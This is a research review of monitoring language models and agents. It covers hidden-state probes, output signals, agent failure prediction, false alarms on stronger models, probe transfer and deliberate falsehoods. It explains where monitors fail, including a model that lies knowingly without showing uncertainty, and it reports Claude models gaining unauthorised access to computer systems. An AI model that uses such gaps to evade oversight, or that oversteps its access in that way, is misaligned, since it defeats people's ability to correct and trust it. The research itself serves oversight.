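The probes had AUROCs of only 0.499 to 0.568 on TruthfulQA answers that were wrong but confident, the errors for which an overseer most needs an additional signal. But these probes were trained on Wikipedia text, not on wrong answers. Tan and colleagues trained probes on self-consistent errors and got better results on such errors.

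### Gains over a strong output baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, directly measured how much hidden states add to other information for detecting wrong answers. Their baseline combined five kinds of information: the answer, the form of the response, its text, the prompt, and signals from token probabilities and repeated samples. They fitted a logistic regression to each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score from a probe on the hidden states.

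In the open-ended task, models read a description of a software weakness or an attack technique and gave its catalogue number. A response counted as wrong if it included a number that does not exist, so the task tests whether models invent numbers rather than whether they choose the right one. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table gives AUROCs, and the baseline includes the model's full response.

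| Task | Model | Output signals | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Open-ended | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The hidden states had a much higher AUROC on the open-ended task but added far less to the baseline, because it was already nearly perfect. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen each catalogue number in a separate sentence and probed the resulting hidden states, the AUROC rose to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline reached only 0.0043.

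The baseline had an unusual advantage on this task because the same catalogue numbers could appear in both the training and the test data, so it could learn which ones were made up. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. An overseer who encounters new made-up numbers would have a weaker baseline, and hidden states might add more.

The gains look more alike as a share of the ranking error that the output signals left, measured as the distance to a perfect score. The probe removed a modest part of that error, about 14% in both open-ended cases and 16% and 17% in the multiple-choice cases.

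A weak baseline can make a probe look far more useful. When Li and colleagues removed the signals from token probabilities and repeated samples, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.568 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.257, but the combined detector was worse than before. Llama's gain also rose, from 0.039 to 0.060, when the baseline lacked the model's explanation of its answer. Studies that report large gains may therefore have left useful output signals out of the comparison.

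This experiment tests each model at only one size, so it cannot show how the gain changes with size. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, the probe's gain over the logit gap nearly vanished as Qwen3 grew, partly because the logit gap itself improved and left little room for the probe to do better. But the gain also shrank as a share of the possible improvement, from about two thirds to 40%, so the probe did lose incremental value in this one model family and task.

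A probe can duplicate information from the prompt as well as output signals. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the accuracy of predicting correct answers by at most 3 percentage points over prompt features. They added 7.4 points to the accuracy of predicting whether a model would refuse a question or invent an answer. The paper argues that the gains differ because a model must compute whether to refuse, but need not represent the outside facts that also determine whether an answer is correct.

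*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in a solution added little across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty. They still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant.

### Can another model's hidden states do as well?

If a probe relies on information that only the answering model has, a probe on another model that reads the same question should do worse. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It trained probes on each model's hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether that model or another would answer correctly.

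On the full test sets, another model's hidden states predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as the model's own states did. This held for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. One reason is that the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a signal that Gemma will answer correctly is also a good sign that Qwen will.

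Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but still none on mathematics, perhaps because a factual answer depends on what a particular model has stored. The advantage matters less in practice than on this subset, because the models usually agree, and when they disagree, signs that the other model is right indicate that this one is wrong. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, showed the same overall pattern, but its hidden states were also better at predicting other models' answers.

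Hidden states can also come from an external model that processes the finished text. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) tested classifiers for finding the first token of each hallucination in text by Mistral 7B. The study measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier finds more of these rare tokens with fewer false alarms. The best classifier scored 0.242 on hidden states from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 0.221 on Mistral's own, against 0.005 for guessing.

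This is weak evidence that the smaller observer is better. The test data had only 57 such tokens, Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier once, and two of their five classifiers did better with Mistral's own states. But the result suggests that much of the signal is available from the text to any model that can read it. The cross-model probes for self-consistent errors also support this, since a large verifier's hidden states accounted for nearly all of the performance there. If another model reading the text does as well as a probe on the stronger model's own hidden states, access to those states adds little, even when a person would see no sign of a problem in the text.

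### Detection without failure prediction

A probe can also add information about a real problem without showing whether that problem will make the final answer wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. They trained a linear probe to tell corrupted contexts from clean ones. Within the corrupted contexts, they then tested whether a higher probe score predicted that the corruption would turn a right final answer into a wrong one.

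| Model | AUROC for corruption | AUROC for final failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B, standard mode | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The two columns are consistent because a probe can detect corruption almost perfectly by giving every corrupted context a high score, without giving higher scores to the cases that end badly. The probe did much better at detecting corruption than the output alone, where the best signal from token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69.

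The researchers trained the probe to detect corruption rather than failure, so its poor result does not show that the hidden states lack information about the final answer. The failure figures are also imprecise because, in standard mode, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, which left few right answers that corruption could turn wrong. Even so, the models often failed for reasons other than the corruption. When Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk had the models redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged far fewer cases, but accuracy did not improve in proportion.

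Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe on final answers, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode on hard mathematics problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 at both sizes. A classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was real but below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful gain. The advantage was no smaller in the larger model.

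They then restarted each failed solution from several points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. Some solutions remained recoverable throughout, while others had a step after which nearly every continuation failed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe rated 47% of the recoverable failures as more likely right than wrong, compared with 81% of the others. A probe of a different design, trained on the success rates of the restarts, ranked the recoverable group higher. The hidden states therefore contained information about recoverability that the ordinary correctness probe did not use well.

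Finding the decisive step was harder. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained for this task never beat the rule in ten runs. The average of five such probes beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably hold some information about where the decisive step is. At 8 billion parameters, the only probe they tested did worse than the rule in all five runs. The labels limit how well any probe could do, because the researchers placed each decisive step using only 4 to 16 restarts per point and usually checked only every second step.

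## Predicting when an agent will fail on a long task

Finding the decisive step is even harder when the model works as an agent. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and chooses its next action. One attempt at a task, or run, can last dozens of steps. A wrong assumption at step 4 may not cause a visible problem until step 60, and the model may write everything in between with high confidence.

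Small risks also add up over many steps. If every step ruins the run with the same probability λ, a run of T steps succeeds with probability (1 − λ)^T, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. With λ at 1%, the probability of success is 90% for 10 steps but 37% for 100. A monitor that reported a 1% risk at every step would be perfectly calibrated, but no step would stand out in the runs that failed.

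The monitor has to combine many step scores into one score for the run. The mean can hide one bad step, just as it can hide one improbable token in an answer. The maximum keeps that step visible, but a longer run is more likely to contain a high score by chance, so the maximum partly measures length.

### Splitting pooled AUROC by task

Researchers usually compute AUROC over runs of many different tasks. A predictor can then score well by identifying hard tasks, even if it uses no information from the run itself. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software-repair tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. The predictor in this example uses no data from the runs and gives every run of the easy task a failure score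 of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9.

The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | Right |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | Wrong |
| Either task | Same task | 18 | Tied |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Every pair within a task is tied, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50.

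The same split works for any number of tasks. Let task u have P(u) failed runs and N(u) successful ones, all by the same model. AUROC is an average over pairs, so we can average the same-task pairs and the cross-task pairs separately and then combine them:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

w = Σ P(u)N(u) / (Σ P(u) × Σ N(u)), with each sum over all tasks

In the example, w is 0.18 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.99. If there are M tasks with equal numbers of attempts, w cannot exceed 1/M. In one collection with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that w was about 0.0007. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would raise that collection's pooled AUROC by only 0.0003. If a study has one attempt per task, its AUROC contains no same-task comparisons, so w is zero.

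Pooled AUROC can therefore fall as agents improve, even if monitoring gets no worse. If a stronger agent solved both tasks nine times out of ten, the predictor would give every run a score of 0.1, and its pooled AUROC would drop from 0.90 to 0.50. The predictor could not distinguish failing from successful runs of the same task with either agent.

### What a run reveals beyond the task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied this split to three public collections of repeated runs. They trained predictors on visible behaviour, such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the tools used. For comparison, they scored each run by how often the same model failed on its other attempts at that task.

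| Collection | Agent models | Runs | Other attempts only, pooled | Behaviour, pooled | Behaviour, within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, after 5 turns | 3 Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-rebench, after 2 to 20 turns | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 67,074 | 0.974 | 0.660 to 0.672 | 0.494 to 0.501 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 0.894 | 0.732 to 0.752 | 0.498 to 0.542 |

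The first two collections contain programming tasks, and the third covers ten domains. In all three, behaviour early in a run separated hard tasks from easy ones better than it separated failed from successful attempts at the same task. Published monitors had the same problem. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one, Automata, and reproduced its pooled AUROC of about 0.80 on complete runs, but after one turn its within-task AUROC was only 0.507.

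Predictions improved as runs went on. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth. Both figures cover the same runs, so the rise is not due to easy or hopeless runs ending early.

### Are stronger agents' failures harder to predict?

Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (correlation −0.662), from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. In the SWE-agent collection, AUROC was 0.636 for Llama 3 8B after ten turns and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

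These results fit the expectation that stronger models' remaining errors are harder to detect, but they come from visible behaviour, not from token probabilities or hidden states. They also rest on only about 1,000 same-task pairs from LiveClawBench, or roughly 59 per model if the pairs are spread evenly. With 59 pairs, a predictor with no information would have a standard error of about 0.075. The two strongest models' scores are therefore indistinguishable from chance, while the weakest model's score is well above it.

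The researchers treat the correlation as an association rather than a causal effect because the models differ in more than capability. Weak agents may fail more visibly, for instance by repeating a command that keeps producing an error, while a strong agent's failed run may look competent until the final check. Nobody has yet tested that explanation on these runs.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested hidden states, but only in two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6 35B. They trained linear probes on the last token after one, three, five and ten turns. Within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. For Laguna, the data ruled out a value of about 0.554 or more, though the researchers had to exclude runs of more than 16,000 tokens. The hidden states did encode the length of the run and the code repository, which help to identify hard tasks. These results suggest that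 the early white-box signal is weak, but two models are too few to show whether it weakens with capability.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang et al., 2026) reports much stronger results for hidden-state probes. In a text-based crafting game, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B predicted failure after the first round with an AUROC of 0.86. In a simulated shop, a probe's AUROC on Qwen3 1.7B rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third. The researchers tested each probe on tasks absent from its training data, so it could not rely on memorised tasks, but it could still have learned which kinds of task are hard.

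Ruan and colleagues computed their AUROCs on attempts pooled across tasks. The crafting game had 100 tasks with eight attempts at each, so at most 1% of the pairs of a successful and a failed attempt came from the same task. Their runs would allow a within-task test, but they do not report one. The probes did contain information beyond a simpler score based on visible behaviour and the average log-probability of the agent's actions, but that information could still be about the task rather than the particular attempt. All three models were small, so the probes could work in them and still weaken in stronger agents.

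### The same confound in reasoning traces

Problem difficulty can mislead researchers even when a model answers a single question without tools. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) scored 192,315 mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1 using only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. Most problems had only one other attempt. The score's AUROC was 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range that Bulut found for published probes.

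Bulut then rebuilt a published probe that reads hidden states from the first four tokens of the reasoning. The data came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with 256 solutions to each of 128 problems. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original 0.84. The AUROC was 0.496 when Bulut compared only solutions to the same problem, using the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions.

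A probe trained on many problems together might miss a within-problem signal because difficulty dominates its training data. To check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training another probe. That probe also performed at chance after four tokens, but reached an AUROC of 0.556 after 32. Separate probes for each problem did well on three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. Those three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, and in two of them the failed solutions were much shorter than the successful ones. So an early signal about the individual attempt exists, but it is small on average and absent for most failures.

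In a separate test on two small models, Bulut added 15 early signals, including token entropy and changes in the hidden states, to a baseline that used only the question and the model's identity. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the change, −0.05 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Which probe results on single answers are in doubt?

The difficulty confound matters most for probes tested on one answer per question without a good measure of difficulty. One example is the probe that predicted whether a program would pass its tests, because its baseline was prompt length, which measures difficulty only crudely. Yuan and colleagues, in their work on hidden error awareness, also got their highest AUROCs with one solution per problem, and their signal was weaker when they compared solutions to the same problem.

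The concern that probes only detect difficulty applies less to other results. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predict success from the question alone, so their probes are supposed to detect how difficult the question is for the model. In Wu and Wei's pairs of true and false statements, a probe cannot use the obscurity of a fact to tell which statement is true. Bulut's comparison is also limited to the first 512 tokens of mathematical reasoning. Probes on finished answers may do better because they can use mistakes the model has already written.

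When each question has only one answer, a probe that detects only difficulty can still help a reviewer decide which answers to check more carefully, because it identifies questions the model usually gets wrong. It cannot help the reviewer choose between two attempts at the same question. Semantic entropy has the same limit because it gives every attempt at a question the same score, so its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5.

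### Why studies disagree about early warnings

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters on questions that required long web searches. They recorded token-probability signals at every step and asked the agent to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Halfway through the runs, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. At the final step, the mean AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85.

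They attribute the late jump to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence in a lead that the agent later drops is a poor predictor of whether its final answer is correct.

To check whether difficulty explained the pattern, Li and colleagues divided one model's BrowseComp tasks into three groups by success rate. In every group, the confidence the model stated just before its last switch predicted the outcome poorly, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57. Five steps after the switch, the AUROCs were 0.74 to 0.82. On command-line tasks, where actions leave lasting changes and agents switched less often, confidence stated halfway through the task was more informative, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models.

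The next table shows how token entropy performs in models of different strength, using AUROCs from their full results averaged over the three question sets. Both entropy scores use the complete run, while stated confidence comes from the halfway point.

| Model | Parameters | Success rate | Mean entropy | Highest token entropy | Halfway confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 41% | 0.650 | 0.697 | 0.583 |
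| Qwen3.5 122B | 122 billion | 39% | 0.706 | 0.700 | 0.585 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 38% | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 50% | 0.325 | 0.644 | 0.561 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 62% | 0.473 | 0.746 | 0.671 |

Mean entropy predicted failure worse than chance in the two most successful models. In DeepSeek V3.2, failed runs tended to have lower mean entropy than successful ones. Mean entropy still carried information, since reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.675, but a monitor that treated high entropy as a warning would tend to rank successful runs as riskier than failed ones. The predictive performance of the highest token entropy in a run does not decline in this way, and it was best in Kimi K2.6, the strongest model. Whether the signal seems to weaken with capability can therefore depend on how a run's entropy is summarised.

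Li and colleagues found no systematic link between a model's confidence halfway through a task and either its size or its success. This is compatible with the negative correlation across the 17 LiveClawBench models, because that correlation concerns visible behaviour compared within tasks, while the figures here are pooled over tasks. The five models here also come from four developers with different training methods.

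In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about early warnings. They score each step by the largest of several risks: improbable content words, repetition, a mismatch between an action and the tool's response, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. The score for a run emphasises its worst steps. On simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, this score predicted failure from complete runs with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.65 for entropy alone.

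With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER flagged 68% of failed airline runs and 97% of failed shop and telephone runs within the first fifth of the conversation. But these percentages don't show how often it also flagged successful runs. A monitor that flagged every run at the first step would detect 100% of failures, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish them from successes.

The full-run AUROC, which was 0.673 on the shop tasks, gives some idea of the missing false-alarm rate. At that AUROC, any threshold that catches 97.3% of failures must also flag at least 31% of successful runs (1 − 0.673/0.973). This bound does not apply exactly to the early flags, because their score changes during the run, but it suggests that many of them were false alarms.

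Both studies also measure progress as a fraction of the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is still running. This can make early prediction look better than it is. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested Automata a quarter of the way through each run, its AUROC was 0.630. When they tested it at a fixed turn, with a similar amount of text, its AUROC was 0.566.

Differences in signals and tasks may explain part of the remaining gap. Repetition is visible before an agent settles on an answer. When Li and colleagues had a second model look for repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, the AUROC at the halfway point was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for stated confidence. Customer service agents can also change bookings and accounts, so their early mistakes may be harder to reverse than an unproductive search. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) concludes that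 the signs of failure in long runs depend on how steps relate to one another, and that sequence probability and stated confidence are not enough.

### Detecting errors in single tool calls

Labelling each action avoids having to trace a final failure back to its cause. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compared each tool call by three small models against a reference answer. A call counted as wrong if it had the wrong tool, arguments or order. The table gives AUROCs measured without any attack on the agent.

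| Model | Hidden-state probe | Token entropy | Mean log-probability | Disagreement among four samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.650 |

Token entropy did better than the probe in all three models, but no difference was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison also favours entropy because it covers the tokens of the call, while the probe uses only the last token before the call, from the last layer. The researchers also had just 1,027 training examples across all three models.

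The probe improved from Qwen2.5 7B to 14B, while entropy got worse. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model made different errors. These AUROCs are also pooled over tasks and steps, so a signal could score well by tracking which steps are hard. The results still show that token probabilities can carry useful information about a single action, even though they predict the outcome of a whole run poorly.

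### How accurate must a monitor be before stopping pays?

Stopping a failing run saves money, but monitoring costs money and false alarms destroy successful runs. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, derive a simple condition. Let g be the share of running costs that stopping saves, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. Then

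cost per solved task with monitoring / cost without = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

The ratio is below 1 only if g > m + r.

Their monitor consists of five small models that read the text of the agent's last three steps. They tested it on runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.622. It caught only 5% of the failures and stopped 1% of the successful runs. Monitoring added about 1.5% to the original total cost, but the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%, which implies that stopping runs early saved about 7% of the original total.

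A more accurate monitor can still cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.747 on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and saved 16% of the running costs, but the monitoring cost 45%. The monitoring cost m can be small for white-box signals, because the agent's own model computes its token probabilities and hidden states anyway. False alarms then become the main cost.

False alarms accumulate because a successful run has to pass every check. If six checks each let 98% of successful runs through and make independent mistakes, only 89% pass all six. Ruan and colleagues therefore set their thresholds together, so that about 90% of successful runs would pass the whole series. This saved up to 60% of the tokens in the crafting game. The probe saves tokens even if it detects only that a task is hard, but an operator who can identify hard tasks in advance could save more by not starting them.

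Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested stopping against that alternative. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many different tasks an agent solved. With a budget of two million tokens, Qwen3.6 35B solved about 167 tasks when tasks were chosen by their expected token use and another model's success rate on them, compared with 53 when the agent took tasks in turn.

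They then added simulated monitors of known accuracy to a similar policy in the Laguna runs. Stopping after five turns helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. The early monitors they had measured reached 0.50 to 0.55. In the SWE-rebench runs, with budgets of two to ten million tokens, even a perfect monitor did not help, perhaps because the policy was already choosing tasks that the agent would probably solve.

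Liang and colleagues found that a lower accuracy was sufficient, which is consistent with these thresholds because they measured the benefit differently. They compared their monitor with running every task to the end, so abandoning hard tasks could count in its favor. They also measured cost per solved task, which can fall even when fewer tasks are solved. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, their monitor reduced the cost per solved task by 24% but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded.

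For web research agents, checking confidence at the end of a run may work better than using it to stop the run early. Li and colleagues flagged runs whose stated confidence was below 80. Of the runs flagged halfway through, 68% went on to fail, barely more than the 62% failure rate overall. That share rose to 95% for runs flagged at the end, although these included only 46% of all failures. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence also gave higher accuracy than making the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped mid-run, for a similar number of steps.

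## Monitoring a stronger model with these signals

When a monitor stops agent runs, a false alarm halts a run that had no error, which does more harm than a wasted check. False alarms are also harder to avoid when a model rarely makes mistakes. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a signal can keep the same AUROC on a stronger model while most of its flags become false.

### Fewer errors, more false alarms

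Suppose a monitor flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers from each of two models, one with a 30% error rate and the other with 3%.

| | Weak model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 2,100 | 210 |
| Right answers flagged | 700 | 970 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 75% | 18% |
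| Wrong answers missed | 900 | 90 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 12.5% | 1.0% |

In general, if e is the error rate, c the share of errors caught and f the share of right answers flagged, then

share of flags that are real errors = ce / (ce + f(1 − e))

With the weak model, a reviewer checks 1.3 flagged answers for each error found. With the stronger model, the reviewer checks 5.6, and may start to dismiss flags too quickly.

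Raising the threshold removes false alarms but makes the monitor miss many more errors. Suppose the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, which gives the monitor an AUROC of about 0.90. For 75% of its flags on the stronger model to be real errors, the threshold must be so high that the monitor catches only about 10% of the errors.

The overseer still misses far fewer errors with the stronger model, 90 instead of 900, and the reviewer has 1,180 flags to check instead of 2,800. Even without a monitor, the stronger model would let through 300 errors, a third as many as the weak model does with one. In this example, then, a weaker signal cannot cancel the benefit of the lower error rate unless people also use the stronger model more. If they ask it ten times as many questions, the monitor misses 900 errors, as many as with the weak model, and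 raises 9,700 false alarms.

When the events being sought are very rare, only a tiny share of flags can be real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for incidents similar to four in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as severe, which is one incident for every 2.3 million flags.

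The scan used text, but a white-box signal that takes little compute could serve the same purpose. A high share of false flags is tolerable when a second automated check can dismiss most of them.

### When the remaining errors cost more

Counting missed errors treats them all as equally harmful. If each error from the stronger model does ten times as much harm, 90 missed errors do as much harm as 900 from the weaker model. The stronger model's errors could be more harmful because people give it more important work, or because mistakes on difficult tasks take longer to notice.

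Higher costs also make false alarms more acceptable. If a check always finds and corrects an error, checking an answer pays when

probability that the answer is wrong × cost of a missed error > cost of a check

For the stronger model, the average flagged answer is worth checking if a missed error costs more than 5.6 times as much as a check. Above about 98 times, even the average unflagged answer is worth checking, so the signal no longer saves many checks, though it can still help the overseer decide which answers to check first. For the weak model, this second threshold is only 8 times the cost of a check.

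This rule requires an estimate of the probability of error, so calibration matters as well as ranking. The rule also depends on how well the monitor detects the errors that remain. If the stronger model repeats most of its mistakes with confidence, the monitor might catch 30% of them instead of 70%. It would then miss 210 errors, and only 8% of its flags would be correct.

### What to redo when the model changes

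A threshold chosen for one model may not suit the next, because post-training can shift all the scores. An overseer who only needs to limit the number of flags can set a new threshold using unlabelled answers, for example by flagging the 5% with the highest entropy. The overseer needs labelled answers to measure how many errors that threshold catches.

Small mistakes in setting a threshold can considerably change a probe's measured detection rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-examined an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the probe caught 73%.

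Calibrating the new model also requires new labelled answers, because a temperature fitted to the old model's probabilities may be wrong for it. For a probe, the overseer can reuse labels that record whether a statement is true, since these don't depend on the model, and refit the probe after running the same statements through the new model. Labels that record whether the old model answered a question correctly may be wrong for the new model, which makes different mistakes.

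Collecting enough labels of that second kind takes more work as models improve, because wrong answers become rarer. Finding 300 wrong answers takes about 1,000 labelled answers at an error rate of 30%, but 10,000 at 3%. Wu and Wei's probes needed fewer labels on larger models, but those probes did not evaluate the model's own answers.

### Can a probe move to another model?

Reusing an old probe would avoid much of this work. The easiest case is a new model built from the old one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes trained on four base models, without changing them, to two successors of each model. One successor was instruction-tuned, and the other was distilled, meaning it was trained to imitate another model's answers. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, AUROC started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by −0.011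 to +0.027. On a separate set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Small losses are still possible, since the confidence intervals for the distilled models extended as low as −0.045 on XSTest. Even if AUROC is unchanged, the old threshold may no longer work.

Moving a probe between separately trained models is harder because the entries of their hidden states have no shared meaning. Even if two hidden states have the same length, entry 17 in one model need not correspond to entry 17 in the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors:

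1. Run each model on the same anchors, and join its hidden states from all layers into one long vector g(a) for each anchor a.
2. Build the vector g(x) for a new input x in the same way.
3. Compute the angle between g(x) and each anchor's vector:

angle = arccos(g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖))

4. Train a probe on the list of angles.

With 300 anchors, models of any size produce a list of 300 angles in the same order, so a probe trained on one model can take another model's angles as input. The new model has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label its answers.

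Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, even though the two models' hidden states have the same number of dimensions. Probes trained on the angles transferred well. In a test across model sizes on MMLU, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer in the other direction was near chance, and even the small model's own probe reached only 0.682.

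But these probes predict which answer option is correct, not whether the model will choose a wrong one. If the 70-billion-parameter model usually chooses correctly, a probe that detects only the model's choice will also score well. Bakker and Louizos found that probes could identify the chosen option almost perfectly, and that probes transferred better when the receiving model was more accurate. The 0.948 result therefore doesn't show that a probe from a small model can find a large model's errors.

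Their mathematics test is closer to error monitoring. After a model had written 128 tokens of a solution, a probe predicted whether its final answer would be correct. Probes trained on the same model had an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.780 for transferred probes. The probes may partly be detecting the problem's difficulty, which is similar for many models.

The method failed on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where the transferred probes scored 0.52 to 0.53 on mathematics. Probes trained on that model's own solutions reached nearly 0.79, so its hidden states contained the signal. An overseer would have needed labelled solutions from the new model to detect this failure, so transferring a probe can save training labels but still requires a labelled test set. In other tests, transfer also reduced performance more at a false-alarm rate of 10% than it did in AUROC.

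### Mistakes and deliberate falsehoods

A monitor may also have to catch false statements that a model makes knowingly rather than by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) separates mistakes from both unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Uncertainty signals can help catch mistakes, but a model that knowingly writes something false may not be uncertain about what to write.

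Suppose a model reliably answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but is then instructed to say "Sydney". It may give "Sydney" a probability of 0.98. If one other token has the remaining probability, the entropy is only 0.10 nats. Repeated samples will nearly always agree, so semantic entropy will also be close to zero. Low entropy shows that the model is likely to write "Sydney", but it isn't evidence that the model is being honest.

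Hidden states may still reveal a deliberate falsehood, because the model has learned the right answer. A probe for deliberate falsehoods should not flag an honest mistake, so an overseer who wants to catch both needs a test for each.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for that belief: the context contradicts the statement, for example through a tool's output; the model reliably gives a different answer when nothing pushes it towards the false one; or its training required it to learn the opposite. Misleading but true statements do not count, so a detector built on this definition would not cover every form of deception.

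### Deception probes and model size

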